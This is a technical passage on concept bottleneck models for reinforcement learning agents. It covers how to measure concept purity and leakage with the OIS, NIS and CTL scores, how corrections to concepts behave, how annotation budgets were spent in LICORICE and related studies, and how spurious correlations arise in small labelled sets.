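When machine labels are already available, a person can check a random sample of them. Suppose a person and a vision-language model both label 100 DoorKey states, and the door is open in 20. The model labels 12 of the open doors as closed and 2 of the 80 closed doors as open. Its overall error is only 14 per cent, but it labels just 40 per cent of the open doors correctly. Because that is less than half, a classifier trained on these labels may never predict "open".

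The experimenter should therefore count misses and false alarms separately, and check whether the mistakes occur in similar states, such as those where the agent stands in the doorway. If they do, a person can relabel states of that kind. The sample also needs enough examples of the rare value. With 12 misses in 20 open doors, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. This range includes 50 per cent, so the experimenter would have to check more open doors to find out whether the labels are usable.

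## Measuring whether a learned concept is pure

Correct labels can make a concept classifier accurate without making it pure. Suppose a DoorKey agent has a concept bottleneck that passes scores between 0 and 1 to f, and a "door open" score above 0.5 counts as predicting that the door is open. A wall divides the grid into a left room, where the agent starts, and a right room, which contains the goal. The table gives invented scores for 100 test states.

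| Door | Agent's room | Number of states | "Door open" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Left | 60 | 0.05 |
| Open | Left | 20 | 0.80 |
| Open | Right | 20 | 0.95 |

The output is correct in every state, so its concept error is 0. But a score of 0.95 also shows that the agent is in the right room, and the policy can use this. For instance, f may send the agent towards the door at 0.80 and towards the goal at 0.95. A person reading the scores would probably mistake the difference for confidence.

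The leak can also spoil a correction. Suppose the door is open and the agent is in the left room, but the output is 0.05, and a person sets it to 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.95 than to 0.80, f may act as if the agent were already in the right room. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance. In this example, reward and concept accuracy could both be perfect.

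### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, call a learned concept pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as its own true value does. They first compute a purity matrix, whose entries are

$$\pi(\hat C,C)_{ij}=\mathrm{AUC}\big(\psi_{ij}(\hat c_i),\,c_j\big)$$

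Here ĉᵢ is the learned representation of concept i, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, and ψᵢⱼ is a small neural network trained to predict cⱼ from ĉᵢ. AUC is the chance that this network gives a higher score to a random state with concept j than to a random state without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For a concept with several values, such as the agent's direction, the entry is the average AUC for telling each value from the rest.

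The oracle matrix π(C, C) comes from the same calculation with the true value cᵢ in place of ĉᵢ. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures how far apart the two matrices are:

$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\lVert\pi(\hat C,C)-\pi(C,C)\rVert_F$$

where k is the number of concepts and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An entry can normally differ by at most 0.5, so the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

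The table applies this to the invented numbers above, with "agent in right room" as the second concept. The output for the room is assumed to be both accurate and pure.

| Predicting from | AUC for "door open" | AUC for "agent in right room" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned "door open" score | 1 | 1 |
| True "door open" value | 1 | 0.875 |
| Learned "agent in right room" score | 0.75 | 1 |
| True "agent in right room" value | 0.75 | 1 |

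All 20 states with the agent in the right room have an open door. Of the 80 states with the agent in the left room, 60 have a closed door and 20 have an open one. The 20 open ones tie with the right-room states, and each tie counts as half, so the true door value predicts the room with an AUC of 60/80 + ½ × 20/80 = 0.875. The learned score predicts the room perfectly, with an AUC of 1, which is 0.125 higher than it should be. The other three entries match, so the OIS is 2/2 × 0.125 = 0.125.

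The oracle matrix matters because true concepts are correlated. The agent has to open the door to reach the right room and has no reason to close it afterwards, so even a perfect door label carries information about the room. If the calculation compared the off-diagonal entries with 0.5 instead of the oracle matrix, two pure outputs would get a score of 0.45. Such correlations are common elsewhere too. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives the example of birds with grey wings, which tend to have grey tails.

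These correlations depend on the agent's policy. An untrained agent may never reach the right room, while a trained one spends part of every episode there. Experimenters should therefore compute both matrices on the same states and recompute them when the policy changes.

The matrix is more informative than the single score. The norm counts missing as well as extra information, so an inaccurate but pure output also raises the OIS. Averaging can also hide a leak. With all 12 DoorKey concepts and no other impurity, the leak in this example would score only 2/12 × 0.125, or about 0.02.

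To test the OIS, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial sets of outputs for the same five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure set, a random number between 0.95 and 1 meant "present" and one between 0 and 0.05 meant "absent". In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any single output revealed all five. Both sets were perfectly accurate. The OIS was 4.7 per cent for the pure set and 22.6 per cent for the impure set. The mutual information gap, which Locatello and colleagues used to rank their models, was 99.93 per cent for both.

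If the small networks had decoded the impure set perfectly, its OIS would have been about 75 per cent. The score therefore depends on how well a small network can decode the outputs, and a low value doesn't prove that an output is pure.

### The niche impurity score

Information can also be spread across several outputs. For example, two outputs might each contain no information about the door but have similar values whenever it is open. The OIS uses one output at a time and would not detect this, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added the niche impurity score (NIS).

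For each true concept j, they first find its niche, which contains every output whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold β:

$$N_j(\beta)=\{\,i:\ |\rho(\hat c_i,c_j)|>\beta\,\}$$

They then hide the niche from a small network h, which has to predict the concept from the remaining outputs. The NIS averages the resulting AUC over all concepts and thresholds:

$$\mathrm{NIS}=\int_0^1\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{AUC}\big(h_j(\hat c_{\neg N_j(\beta)}),\,c_j\big)\,d\beta$$

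In practice they compute it at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A score near 0.5 means that outputs that seem unrelated to a concept contain no information about it, and a score of 1 means that those outputs can predict the concept perfectly.

The NIS doesn't subtract an oracle value, so correlated concepts raise it even when every output is pure. In the invented DoorKey numbers, the true door and room values have a correlation of 0.61. At higher thresholds, a pure "door open" output counts as unrelated to the room but still predicts it with an AUC of 0.875, so two pure outputs would get an NIS of about 0.62. The NIS is therefore more useful for comparing two models on the same states than for judging one model alone.

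### How leakage arises in soft and hard concept layers

A soft concept layer passes scores to f, as in the DoorKey example. If g and f train together, any extra information that raises reward lowers the total loss, so training tends to store it in the scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger weight on the concept loss reduced leakage in image and table classifiers but did not eliminate it. Beyond a certain weight, the models learned the task badly or leakage rose again.

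Separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The images for this second task contained no fours or fives, so the true concept values were always "no" and could support only 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent.

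A soft score for "four" could reveal information about which other digit an image shows, because the score reflects how far the image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance differs from digit to digit. Similarly, a DoorKey classifier might be slightly less confident about the door when the agent stands far from it, so its score would also carry information about the agent's position. Freezing g before f learns, as LICORICE does, wouldn't remove that information from a soft score.

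Mahinpei and colleagues then measured purity in artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the task was to judge whether at least two were present. An output trained on one concept should predict the other two with an AUC of about 0.5. In all three jointly trained models they tested, such outputs had AUCs above 0.6 for concepts they weren't supposed to represent. This happened even when the model had labels for all three concepts.

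Leaving out a concept made leakage worse. In a model with outputs for only two of the concepts, each output predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75. The model solved the task with an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two concepts alone would allow at most 0.875. Adding a free output for the missing concept didn't help, because the output didn't represent that concept consistently across training runs. Training would probably push an agent toward the same leakage if its concept list omitted something the task requires.

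A hard concept layer passes only the winning category to f, so f gets the same input whether the confidence was 0.80 or 0.95. If g and f are trained separately, Parisini and colleagues therefore treat hard layers as free of leakage by definition. Under the stricter definition of Almudévar and colleagues, a wrong category can still leak information. For example, if a classifier misses an open door only when the agent stands in the doorway, the mistake reveals the agent's position.

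The error rate limits how much a hard output can leak in this way. If a yes-or-no concept is wrong in 5 per cent of states, its output can carry at most 0.29 bits of other information once the true value is known. At an error rate of 27 per cent, the limit is 0.84 bits. A hard concept trained on too few labels can therefore leak more.

Several hard concepts together can also carry information that none of them is meant to represent. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless yes-or-no concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random, and found that even a modest number of them captured more about the images than one might expect. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of state, so f may reconstruct a good deal from a long list of concepts even if each one is pure.

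### What the impurity scores can miss

Parisini and colleagues object to the OIS because it was clearly above zero even for hard, separately trained models. It also varied widely when they repeated the measurement on the same model, since each measurement trains new networks. They propose two scores based on mutual information instead. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

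where y is the correct answer to the task, I is mutual information and H is entropy. It measures how much more the learned concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues gave each model's final classifier the true concepts and measured how much less accurate it was than a classifier trained on true concepts from the start. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS, and CTL correlated more strongly on every dataset. An agent has no correct answer in the usual sense, but an experimenter could use the action that a well-trained reference policy would choose.

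All of these scores can miss unlabelled information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared image models that differed greatly in how much their concept predictions depended on the relevant part of the picture. Both the OIS and the NIS indicated no impurity in any of the models, because these scores compare outputs only with the listed concepts. Similarly, a "door open" score might also encode how long an episode has lasted. If time isn't one of the 12 concepts, the purity matrix has no column that would reveal this.

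Low leakage also doesn't show that the model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four architectures had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0, far below the others, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Penalising extra information during training

Hard layers and better concept lists can reduce leakage, and training can also penalise it directly. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on I(X; C), the information that predicted concepts retain about the input. The model is still trained to predict the concepts and the class, so the penalty should mainly remove information that isn't useful for either prediction.

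They tested the penalty on photographs of birds, using several kinds of concept bottleneck. The table gives the OIS in per cent for the version of the penalty that estimates I(X; C) directly. The last two columns show the results after they removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species.

| Model | All concepts | All concepts, with penalty | Half removed | Half removed, with penalty |
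|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, joint training | 4.31 | 2.56 | 15.71 | 12.47 |
| Hard concepts, separate training | 3.77 | 3.69 | 14.27 | 14.00 |
| Concept vectors trained with interventions (IntCEM) | 8.74 | 6.07 | 20.85 | 18.04 |
| Concepts predicted in sequence (AR-CBM) | 3.90 | 2.72 | 14.16 | 11.09 |
| Concepts with predicted uncertainty (ProbCBM) | 4.30 | 2.57 | 16.01 | 13.05 |

The penalty clearly lowered the score in four of the five models. In the fifth, the hard model with separate training, the change was much smaller than the variation between runs. The NIS also fell, for example from 65.0 to 59.5 per cent for hard concepts with joint training. Accuracy at naming the species rose by between 0.5 and 4.7 percentage points, while concept accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

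Removing concepts had a much larger effect than the penalty. It multiplied the OIS of the unpenalised models by 2.4 to 3.8, and the penalty reversed only a small part of this increase. Anyone designing a bottleneck for an agent should therefore first make sure the concept list covers what the task requires.

The absolute scores need some caution. Parisini and colleagues would count hard concepts with separate training as free of leakage, but these have an OIS of 3.77 per cent, so part of the score probably reflects prediction errors or noise. The table omits an ordinary soft model with joint training that Galliamov and colleagues also tested. Its unpenalised scores, an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and an NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31, are identical to those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported for their artificial pure set, which may be a copying error.

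### Purity costs more labels than accuracy

To measure concept error for "door open", an annotator labels only the door, but the purity matrix requires the true value of every concept in every test state. In DoorKey, that is 12 values per state, and training the small networks requires more labelled states. A researcher who has only 130 labels, all for "door open", can't compute any of the matrix's off-diagonal entries.

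Small test sets also give unreliable entries. Suppose an annotator labels every concept in 30 states, and one concept is present in six of them. An output that contains no information about this concept would have an AUC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95 per cent of such tests, so the AUC of 0.6 that Mahinpei and colleagues found would be indistinguishable from chance. With 300 states, 60 of which have the concept, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58. But this requires 3,600 concept values, as many as LICORICE's entire DoorKey budget, and LICORICE's training labels can't be reused for the test.

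The OIS adds to the problem by squaring the differences, which makes random errors in the entries accumulate instead of cancelling out. A small test set can therefore make pure concepts look impure.

No published study seems to have measured the OIS or NIS on a reinforcement learning agent. Ye and colleagues evaluate their agents by reward and concept error. In a simulator, a program could supply the missing labels automatically, so labelling effort alone can't explain the lack of measurements. Where people have to label the states, checking a few suspicious pairs, such as "door open" and the agent's room, is more realistic. For one pair, 300 test states would need 600 labels.

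### Correcting a concept and watching the action

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value and leaves everything else unchanged. If f uses "door open" only for its meaning, correcting a wrong value should improve the agent's action or leave it as it was. If the action gets worse, f may have relied on something else in the predicted value.

This test can reveal problems that accuracy can miss. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with a concept loss weight of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both predicted every concept and class correctly. They then gave each model's final classifier the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on true concepts. The classifier from the model with a weight of 0.1 was just as accurate, but the one from the model with a weight of 0.01 was 67 percentage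 points less accurate. It had evidently learned to rely on the exact concept scores rather than the concepts they were supposed to represent.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor results after interventions prove leakage, but good results don't rule it out. Some models learn to handle corrected concepts because their training includes them, even though their concept vectors still contain a lot of extra information.

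#### LICORICE's intervention experiment

Ye and colleagues tested interventions on agents trained with LICORICE. They first deliberately made the concepts less accurate. In PixelCartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every predicted concept. In three environments with categorical concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 0.2. With 12 concepts, as in DoorKey, about 7 per cent of states would keep all their original values.

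They then individually set each concept to its true value and ranked the concepts by how much reward this recovered. Finally, they corrected the concepts in that order, keeping earlier corrections in place. The noise greatly reduced reward, and reward rose as they corrected more concepts. This is good evidence that the policies respond sensibly to the concept values.

The intervention test is weaker evidence of purity, because the interventions mostly removed errors that the researchers had just added, which returned f to the kind of input it was trained on. A harder test would correct only g's own mistakes, to which f may have adapted during training. For example, the DoorKey agent trained with Random-Q learned to earn a high reward from many wrong concept values, and correct values might well make its policy perform worse. The test also applied the most helpful corrections first, which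 favoured a good result.

#### When a partial correction does harm

A person supervising an agent will seldom correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Their image models had a concept layer and a side channel for additional information. They trained the models on 80 different selections of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders.

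Some of the models had an extra training loss that rewarded good predictions once all concepts were correct. For these models, full correction helped slightly on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the correction orders, the model's loss was higher at least once than with no corrections. A second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4 per cent. The harm was usually small. The largest increase in loss during correction averaged 0.0054 without the second loss and 0.0004 with it, and accuracy at naming the species stayed at about 78 per cent.

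Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if the model retains all the information the task needs and keeps each concept's information in its own output. But Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can still do unlimited harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly.

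They also point out that a partial correction can create a combination of concepts that was absent from training. Suppose the DoorKey agent is in the right room with the door open, but g outputs "left room" and "closed". Correcting only the room produces "right room" and "closed", a pair that rarely occurs in training, so f may choose a poor action even if both outputs are pure. A bad result after a partial correction is therefore a reason to look for leakage, but doesn't prove it.

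#### A test that needs few labels

Correcting concepts throughout an episode requires their true values at every step, but an experimenter can also intervene in single states. *Prism* does this with its Go agent, replacing the assigned concept with five alternatives in each of 500 positions and counting how often the agent's move changes. A changed move shows that the concept influences the agent's choice, but not whether it does so correctly.

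In DoorKey, an experimenter could extend Ye and colleagues' two examples to 50 states in which the agent faces the door and the best action depends on whether it is open. The experimenter would label the door and judge the best action once for each state, then count how often correcting "door open" also corrects the action. To look for the leak in the invented example, the experimenter would keep the door open and the agent in the left room, and set the score to 0.80, 0.95 and 1 in turn. All three values mean "open", so if the action changes between them, f is using more information from the score than whether the door is open.

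## How concept quality changes with the annotation budget

The amount of work in an annotation budget depends on whether it counts states or individual concept values. LICORICE's budget counts fully labelled states, so its 300 DoorKey states contain 3,600 concept values and its 5,000 Pong states contain 35,000. Ye and colleagues describe their smaller budgets as "500 or fewer concept labels", which is easy to misread as a count of individual values.

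The table converts four budgets to the same units. The last column assumes that Laguna and colleagues' queries were spread evenly over their ten concepts.

| Study | Reported budget | Single concept values | Values per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, DoorKey | 300 states | 3,600 | 300 |
| Laguna and colleagues, one round | 320 labels | 320 | 32 |
| Bobu and colleagues, one spatial concept | 500 labels | 500 | 500 |
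| Debole and colleagues, faces | 340 images | 13,260 | 340 |

Of the first two budgets, LICORICE's contains 11 times as many values, although they look almost equal. The total better indicates how much of an annotator's time is needed, while the number per concept better indicates how hard the learning problem is. The robot study by Bobu and colleagues used far fewer labels in total than LICORICE, but more per concept.

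Counting each concept value separately can also overstate the annotation work. In the skin lesion images that Debole and colleagues used, the seven concepts are seven types of lesion, and each image shows exactly one. An expert who names the type supplies all seven values with one judgement. DoorKey's 46 possible concept values likewise take only 12 judgements per state.

Some concepts are also harder to annotate than others. For chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted medical experts and set the cost of a concept at 1 if it was very easy to annotate, 3 if moderately difficult and 10 if very difficult. Fully labelling an image with ten very easy concepts and two very difficult ones would cost 30, 20 of it for the two difficult ones.

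### LICORICE at smaller budgets

Ye and colleagues ran LICORICE with three annotation budgets in each environment. A round is one iteration of collecting labels and then training the policy.

| Environment | States labelled | Rounds | Concept error | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (mean squared error) | 300 / 400 / 500 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.77 / 1.00 |
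| DoorKey | 100 / 200 / 300 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.26 / 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| DynamicObstacles | 100 / 200 / 300 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Boxing | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Pong | 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.65 / 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

In DoorKey, the average state had about three wrong concept values out of 12 with 100 labelled states, and less than one with 300. Part of this improvement came from using two rounds instead of one. A separate run with 300 states and one round had an error of 0.09, so tripling the labels alone cut the error to about a third.

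More labels don't help much if they are poorly chosen. Random-Q, which requests labels at random points in training, had DoorKey errors of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.27 at the same three budgets, so LICORICE with 100 states did about as well as Random-Q with 300. Sequential-Q, which labels the first states the agent encounters, had an error that fell only from 0.51 to 0.45. Wrong labels also limit how much a larger budget helps. When GPT-4o supplied the labels, LICORICE's DoorKey error fell from 0.45 to 0.33 and then to 0.31, which is roughly GPT-4o's own error.

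The sweep makes small budgets look somewhat better than they would be in practice. For each budget, Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds that gave the highest value of reward minus concept error. In practice, someone would have to pay an annotator for new labels to test each alternative schedule, because each one visits different states. The budget includes the validation labels used to decide when to stop training, but not the labels for the 100 evaluation episodes used to measure concept error.

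### Nearly perfect reward with mostly wrong concepts

Ye and colleagues normally raised the annotation budget until LICORICE reached 99 per cent of the maximum reward. In Pong, 1,000 labelled states were enough to reach that level, but 65 per cent of the concept values were still wrong. They continued raising the budget until concept error was below 0.25, which took 5,000 states.

The final figure, an error of 0.24, is also less certain than the others. Its standard deviation over five runs is 0.16, so a 95 per cent interval for the mean is about 0.04 to 0.44, which just includes the 0.43 measured with 3,000 states.

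Strict scoring can explain the high error in Pong. Its concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values, and a prediction counts as correct only if it matches exactly. Predicting 61 when the ball is at position 60 is an error, even though one pixel hardly matters when the paddle is several pixels long. In Boxing, by contrast, a prediction within 5 pixels counts as correct.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the network's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one pixel, and it rounds them to whole numbers. The rounded estimates would match the true value only 38 per cent of the time, giving a concept error of 0.62, close to the figure for 1,000 states. Under Boxing's rule, the same estimates would have an error of almost zero. If Pong's estimates are also rounded and have normally distributed errors, its three measured concept errors correspond to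 standard deviations of about 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 pixels, and all three agents would locate the ball accurately enough to play.

Other results from these experiments support this explanation. With GPT-4o's labels for 5,000 states, the Pong agent had a concept error of about 0.7 and earned 13 per cent of the maximum reward. Sequential-Q with 1,000 correctly labelled states had an error of 0.74 and earned 91 per cent. The exact-match errors are about the same but the rewards are very different, so the two networks must have made different kinds of mistake, and Sequential-Q's predictions were probably much closer to the true values.

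Near misses are only one possibility. The policy could ignore some concepts, such as the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), so errors in them wouldn't reduce the reward. The concept network could also be consistently wrong, for example by always placing the ball ten pixels too low, and f could learn to compensate. The training loss doesn't favour near misses over larger errors, because it treats the values as unrelated categories. 5,000 states also provide, on average, only about seven examples for each of the 704 values of jerk, with fewer for the rare ones.

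Reward doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Reporting the average distance between predicted and true values for each concept would help a great deal, and it requires no new labels. Until someone reports it, readers can't conclude from an error of 0.65 that the agent misunderstands the game, or from a reward of 0.99 that a person can trust its concepts.

The exact-match rule can't explain the gap everywhere. DoorKey's concepts have at most six values, so a wrong value is usually a substantial mistake, yet Random-Q still earned a high reward despite many such mistakes. The reward model of Laguna and colleagues showed a similar gap.

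Low reward isn't reliable evidence of bad concepts either. In DynamicObstacles, the runs without active choice averaged only 0.58 of the maximum reward, yet their concept error rounded to 0.00. Some of these runs may have failed because f learned badly from good concepts. Reward and concept error are more closely linked in tasks that demand more precision, such as PixelCartPole, where balancing the pole requires accurate velocities.

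### Buying labels early or late

Collecting labels over several rounds instead of one reduced the number needed in three of the four environments where Ye and colleagues tested it. In Boxing, collecting all 3,000 labels in one round gave a concept error of 0.14, no better than LICORICE's 0.11 with 1,000 labels over five rounds. In PixelCartPole, labeling 500 states in one round gave a larger error and less reward than labeling 400 in three. In DoorKey, 300 states in one round gave the same error as 200 in two. Using several rounds made no difference in DynamicObstacles because its concepts are easy to learn from any states.

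Very small rounds may not be worthwhile, however. In the schedules Ye and colleagues selected, no round had fewer than 100 states, and the smallest budgets in the three simpler environments worked best with a single round.

On DoorKey, LICORICE with one round collects its labels as early as Disagreement-Q does, but its concept error was only 0.09, compared with about 0.4 for Disagreement-Q. LICORICE fills its pool by running the untrained agent for about 30,000 steps, which is probably long enough for the agent to open the door by accident several times. Most of Disagreement-Q's disadvantage must therefore come from something other than timing, most likely near-identical states.

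### New states, near-copies and repeated labels

Ye and colleagues measured how varied the labelled states were by computing each state's average distance, in concept values, to its ten nearest labelled neighbours. In DoorKey this was 1.12 for LICORICE and 0.25 without the step that thins out similar states. If the concepts are coded as whole numbers, two states that differ are at least 1 apart, so an average of 0.25 means that at least three quarters of these neighbours had the same 12 concept values as the state they were compared with. Without that step, the annotator labelled much the same situation repeatedly, and the concept error was 0.20 instead of 0.05.

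Labelling the same state several times is meant to correct an annotator's mistakes. Suppose each label for a yes-or-no concept has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. By the rule of thumb for random errors, 300 labels on different states are worth about 192 correct ones, while majority votes on 100 states, each labelled three times, are worth only about 89. Labelling new states is therefore better for training, provided that the states really are new and the annotator's mistakes are random.

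Repeated labels are more useful in a test set than in a training set. If a classifier is wrong in 5 per cent of states and the test labels are wrong in 10 per cent, independently of the classifier's mistakes, the measured error is 14 per cent. Taking the majority of three labels per state reduces this to about 7.5 per cent.

### More concepts or more labels for each

At four seconds per picture plus half a second per concept, an annotator can label 300 states with 12 concepts in 50 minutes, or 187 states with 24. Doubling the number of concepts reduces the number of states by about 38 per cent, rather than the half that counting single values would suggest, because the four seconds per picture stay the same.

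Covering every concept the task needs comes first, because more labels for the listed concepts wouldn't fix the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found when a required concept was missing. Concepts beyond those only take labels away from the others. Locatello and colleagues' advice to label more factors coarsely also favors covering more concepts. In Pong, it would mean replacing 176 ball positions with perhaps ten zones. Each zone would then have many examples, although the policy might need finer positions to play well.

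Labelling fewer concepts can do harm without reducing accuracy much. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes bird classifiers trained with labels for only a random subset of the 112 attributes. Ordinary bottlenecks lost accuracy. Models that represent each concept with a vector, and hybrids that add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, lost only a little species and concept accuracy. However, the hybrids responded poorly when people corrected their concepts.

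### Dividing 300 labelled DoorKey states

Suppose one person will label 300 DoorKey states in full and no program can supply further labels. A reasonable division is:

1. 110 states from the untrained agent, chosen by disagreement from a thinned pool.
2. 110 states chosen in the same way after the first round of policy training.
3. 60 test states from the finished agent, drawn at random from 60 different episodes.
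4. 20 of the test states a second time, in random order, to check whether the annotator is consistent.

The 220 states in the two training rounds include those set aside to decide when to stop training. Judging from LICORICE's results with 200 and 300 states, using the other 80 of the 300 states to measure accuracy instead of for training would raise the concept error from 0.05 to about 0.08.

Even 60 test states give only a rough estimate of a concept's error. If "door open" is wrong in 5 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its error runs from about 4 to 18 per cent. That is enough to tell a usable concept from a useless one, but not to tell an error of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent. Making that distinction takes several hundred labelled test states, more than training requires. If the 20 repeated labels often disagree, it would be better to clarify the concept's definition than to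 label more states.

A budget of 300 single values would cover only 25 full states with 12 concepts each. LICORICE had a concept error of 0.26 with 100 full states, so a 12-concept bottleneck would be a poor use of this budget. The same 300 values would be enough to train and test a probe for "door open" on a trained agent, with 240 for training and 60 for testing.

### Does purity improve with more labels?

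The evidence so far concerns accuracy. Debole and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons that also measure something close to purity, a disentanglement score. They trained the same kind of concept bottleneck image classifier with concept labels for either 340 images or the whole training set.

To compute the score, they train random forests to predict each true concept from all the learned ones, and record how much each learned concept contributes to each prediction. If P_ij is the share of learned concept i's contributions that goes to true concept j, and there are k concepts, the usual definition is

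$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

A learned concept scores 1 if it helps to predict only one true concept. With 12 true concepts, it scores 0.72 if it contributes equally to predicting two of them, and 0 if it contributes equally to predicting all 12. The overall score is a weighted average of the learned concepts' scores.

| Dataset | Concept macro F1, 340 images | Concept macro F1, all images | Disentanglement, 340 images | Disentanglement, all images |
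|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Skin lesions | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Birds | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

More labels improved both disentanglement and the accuracy score on every dataset. On faces and birds, disentanglement doubled while the accuracy score rose by less than a third. A model with an only moderately lower accuracy score may therefore have concepts that are much more mixed up with one another.

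Higher concept accuracy does not always mean better disentanglement. On birds, Debole and colleagues' own method, using DINO latents and 340 labelled images, had a higher concept F1 than the fully labelled bottleneck (0.89 against 0.86) but a lower disentanglement score (0.71 against 0.75).

Active choice, which picks the concept values to label by uncertainty, also gave higher disentanglement than labelling random images in full, by 0.01 to 0.05. The differences are small and come from only three runs each, but they favour active choice in all eight combinations of dataset and latents, including three where it gave a lower F1. Disentanglement may be higher because active choice spreads each round's labels over more images, so the classifier sees more combinations of concepts.

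The disentanglement score is a poor measure of leakage, however. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a version of it on their artificial pure and impure outputs, which scored 99.99 and 99.50 per cent respectively. The improvement in the table may largely reflect fewer mistakes rather than less leakage, since a forest that receives an inaccurate "grey wing" output will rely on "grey tail" to compensate. The score also has no baseline to account for correlations between the true concepts.

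Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the kind of supervision rather than the number of labels, and found that more supervision didn't always give purer concepts. Concept whitening, which trains the units of a normalisation layer to align with labelled concepts, gave concepts no purer than those from some methods trained without concept labels. They also found that shrinking the network that predicts the concepts made the concepts less accurate and less pure. This matters for small annotation budgets because a smaller network is commonly used to avoid overfitting when labels are few.

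An experimenter could measure leakage at each budget with a test from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. The test uses the concepts whose true values correlate least with the correct answer. One classifier predicts the answer from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from their predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values contain information that the true ones don't. For an agent, a reference policy's action could serve as the correct answer. The 60 test states in the allocation above already have the necessary concept labels, though 60 is few for training and testing two classifiers.

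No published experiment seems to vary the number of labelled states for a reinforcement learning agent and measure the purity of its concepts, so the effect of budget on purity in agents can only be inferred from accuracy. This inference has some basis in DoorKey, because the error rate of a hard output limits how much it can leak. For a yes-or-no concept with LICORICE's average error, leakage could be anywhere from zero to 0.83 bits with 100 labelled states, but at most 0.44 with 200 and 0.29 with 300. A low error doesn't set a comparable limit for PixelCartPole's continuous concepts.

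## Whether spurious correlations in a small labelled set persist

A concept classifier can have a low error on the states an agent visits and still have learned the wrong property. Suppose an annotator labels 50 DoorKey states for "door open", and in all 50 the door is open exactly when the agent has the key. These labels fit "has key" as well as "door open", so a learning algorithm can't determine from them which one the annotator meant. "Has key" is a spurious correlate because it coincides with the concept in the labelled states but isn't part of the concept's meaning. Distinguishing the two requires a labelled state where they differ, such as one in which the agent has the key but the door is still closed.

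### Why the classifier takes the easier feature

When two features fit the labels equally well, a classifier usually relies on the one that is easier to learn. For a probe, how easy a feature is to learn depends largely on how strongly it changes the latent. Suppose one number in the latent is +1 when the agent has the key and −1 when it doesn't, and another is +0.2 when the door is open and −0.2 when it is closed. To produce a score of m, logistic regression needs a weight of m on the key number or 5m on the door number, so the penalty on squared weights is 25 times as high for the door. If the features coincide in every labelled state, the solution with the lowest penalty takes 96 per cent of the score from the key and 4 per cent from the door.

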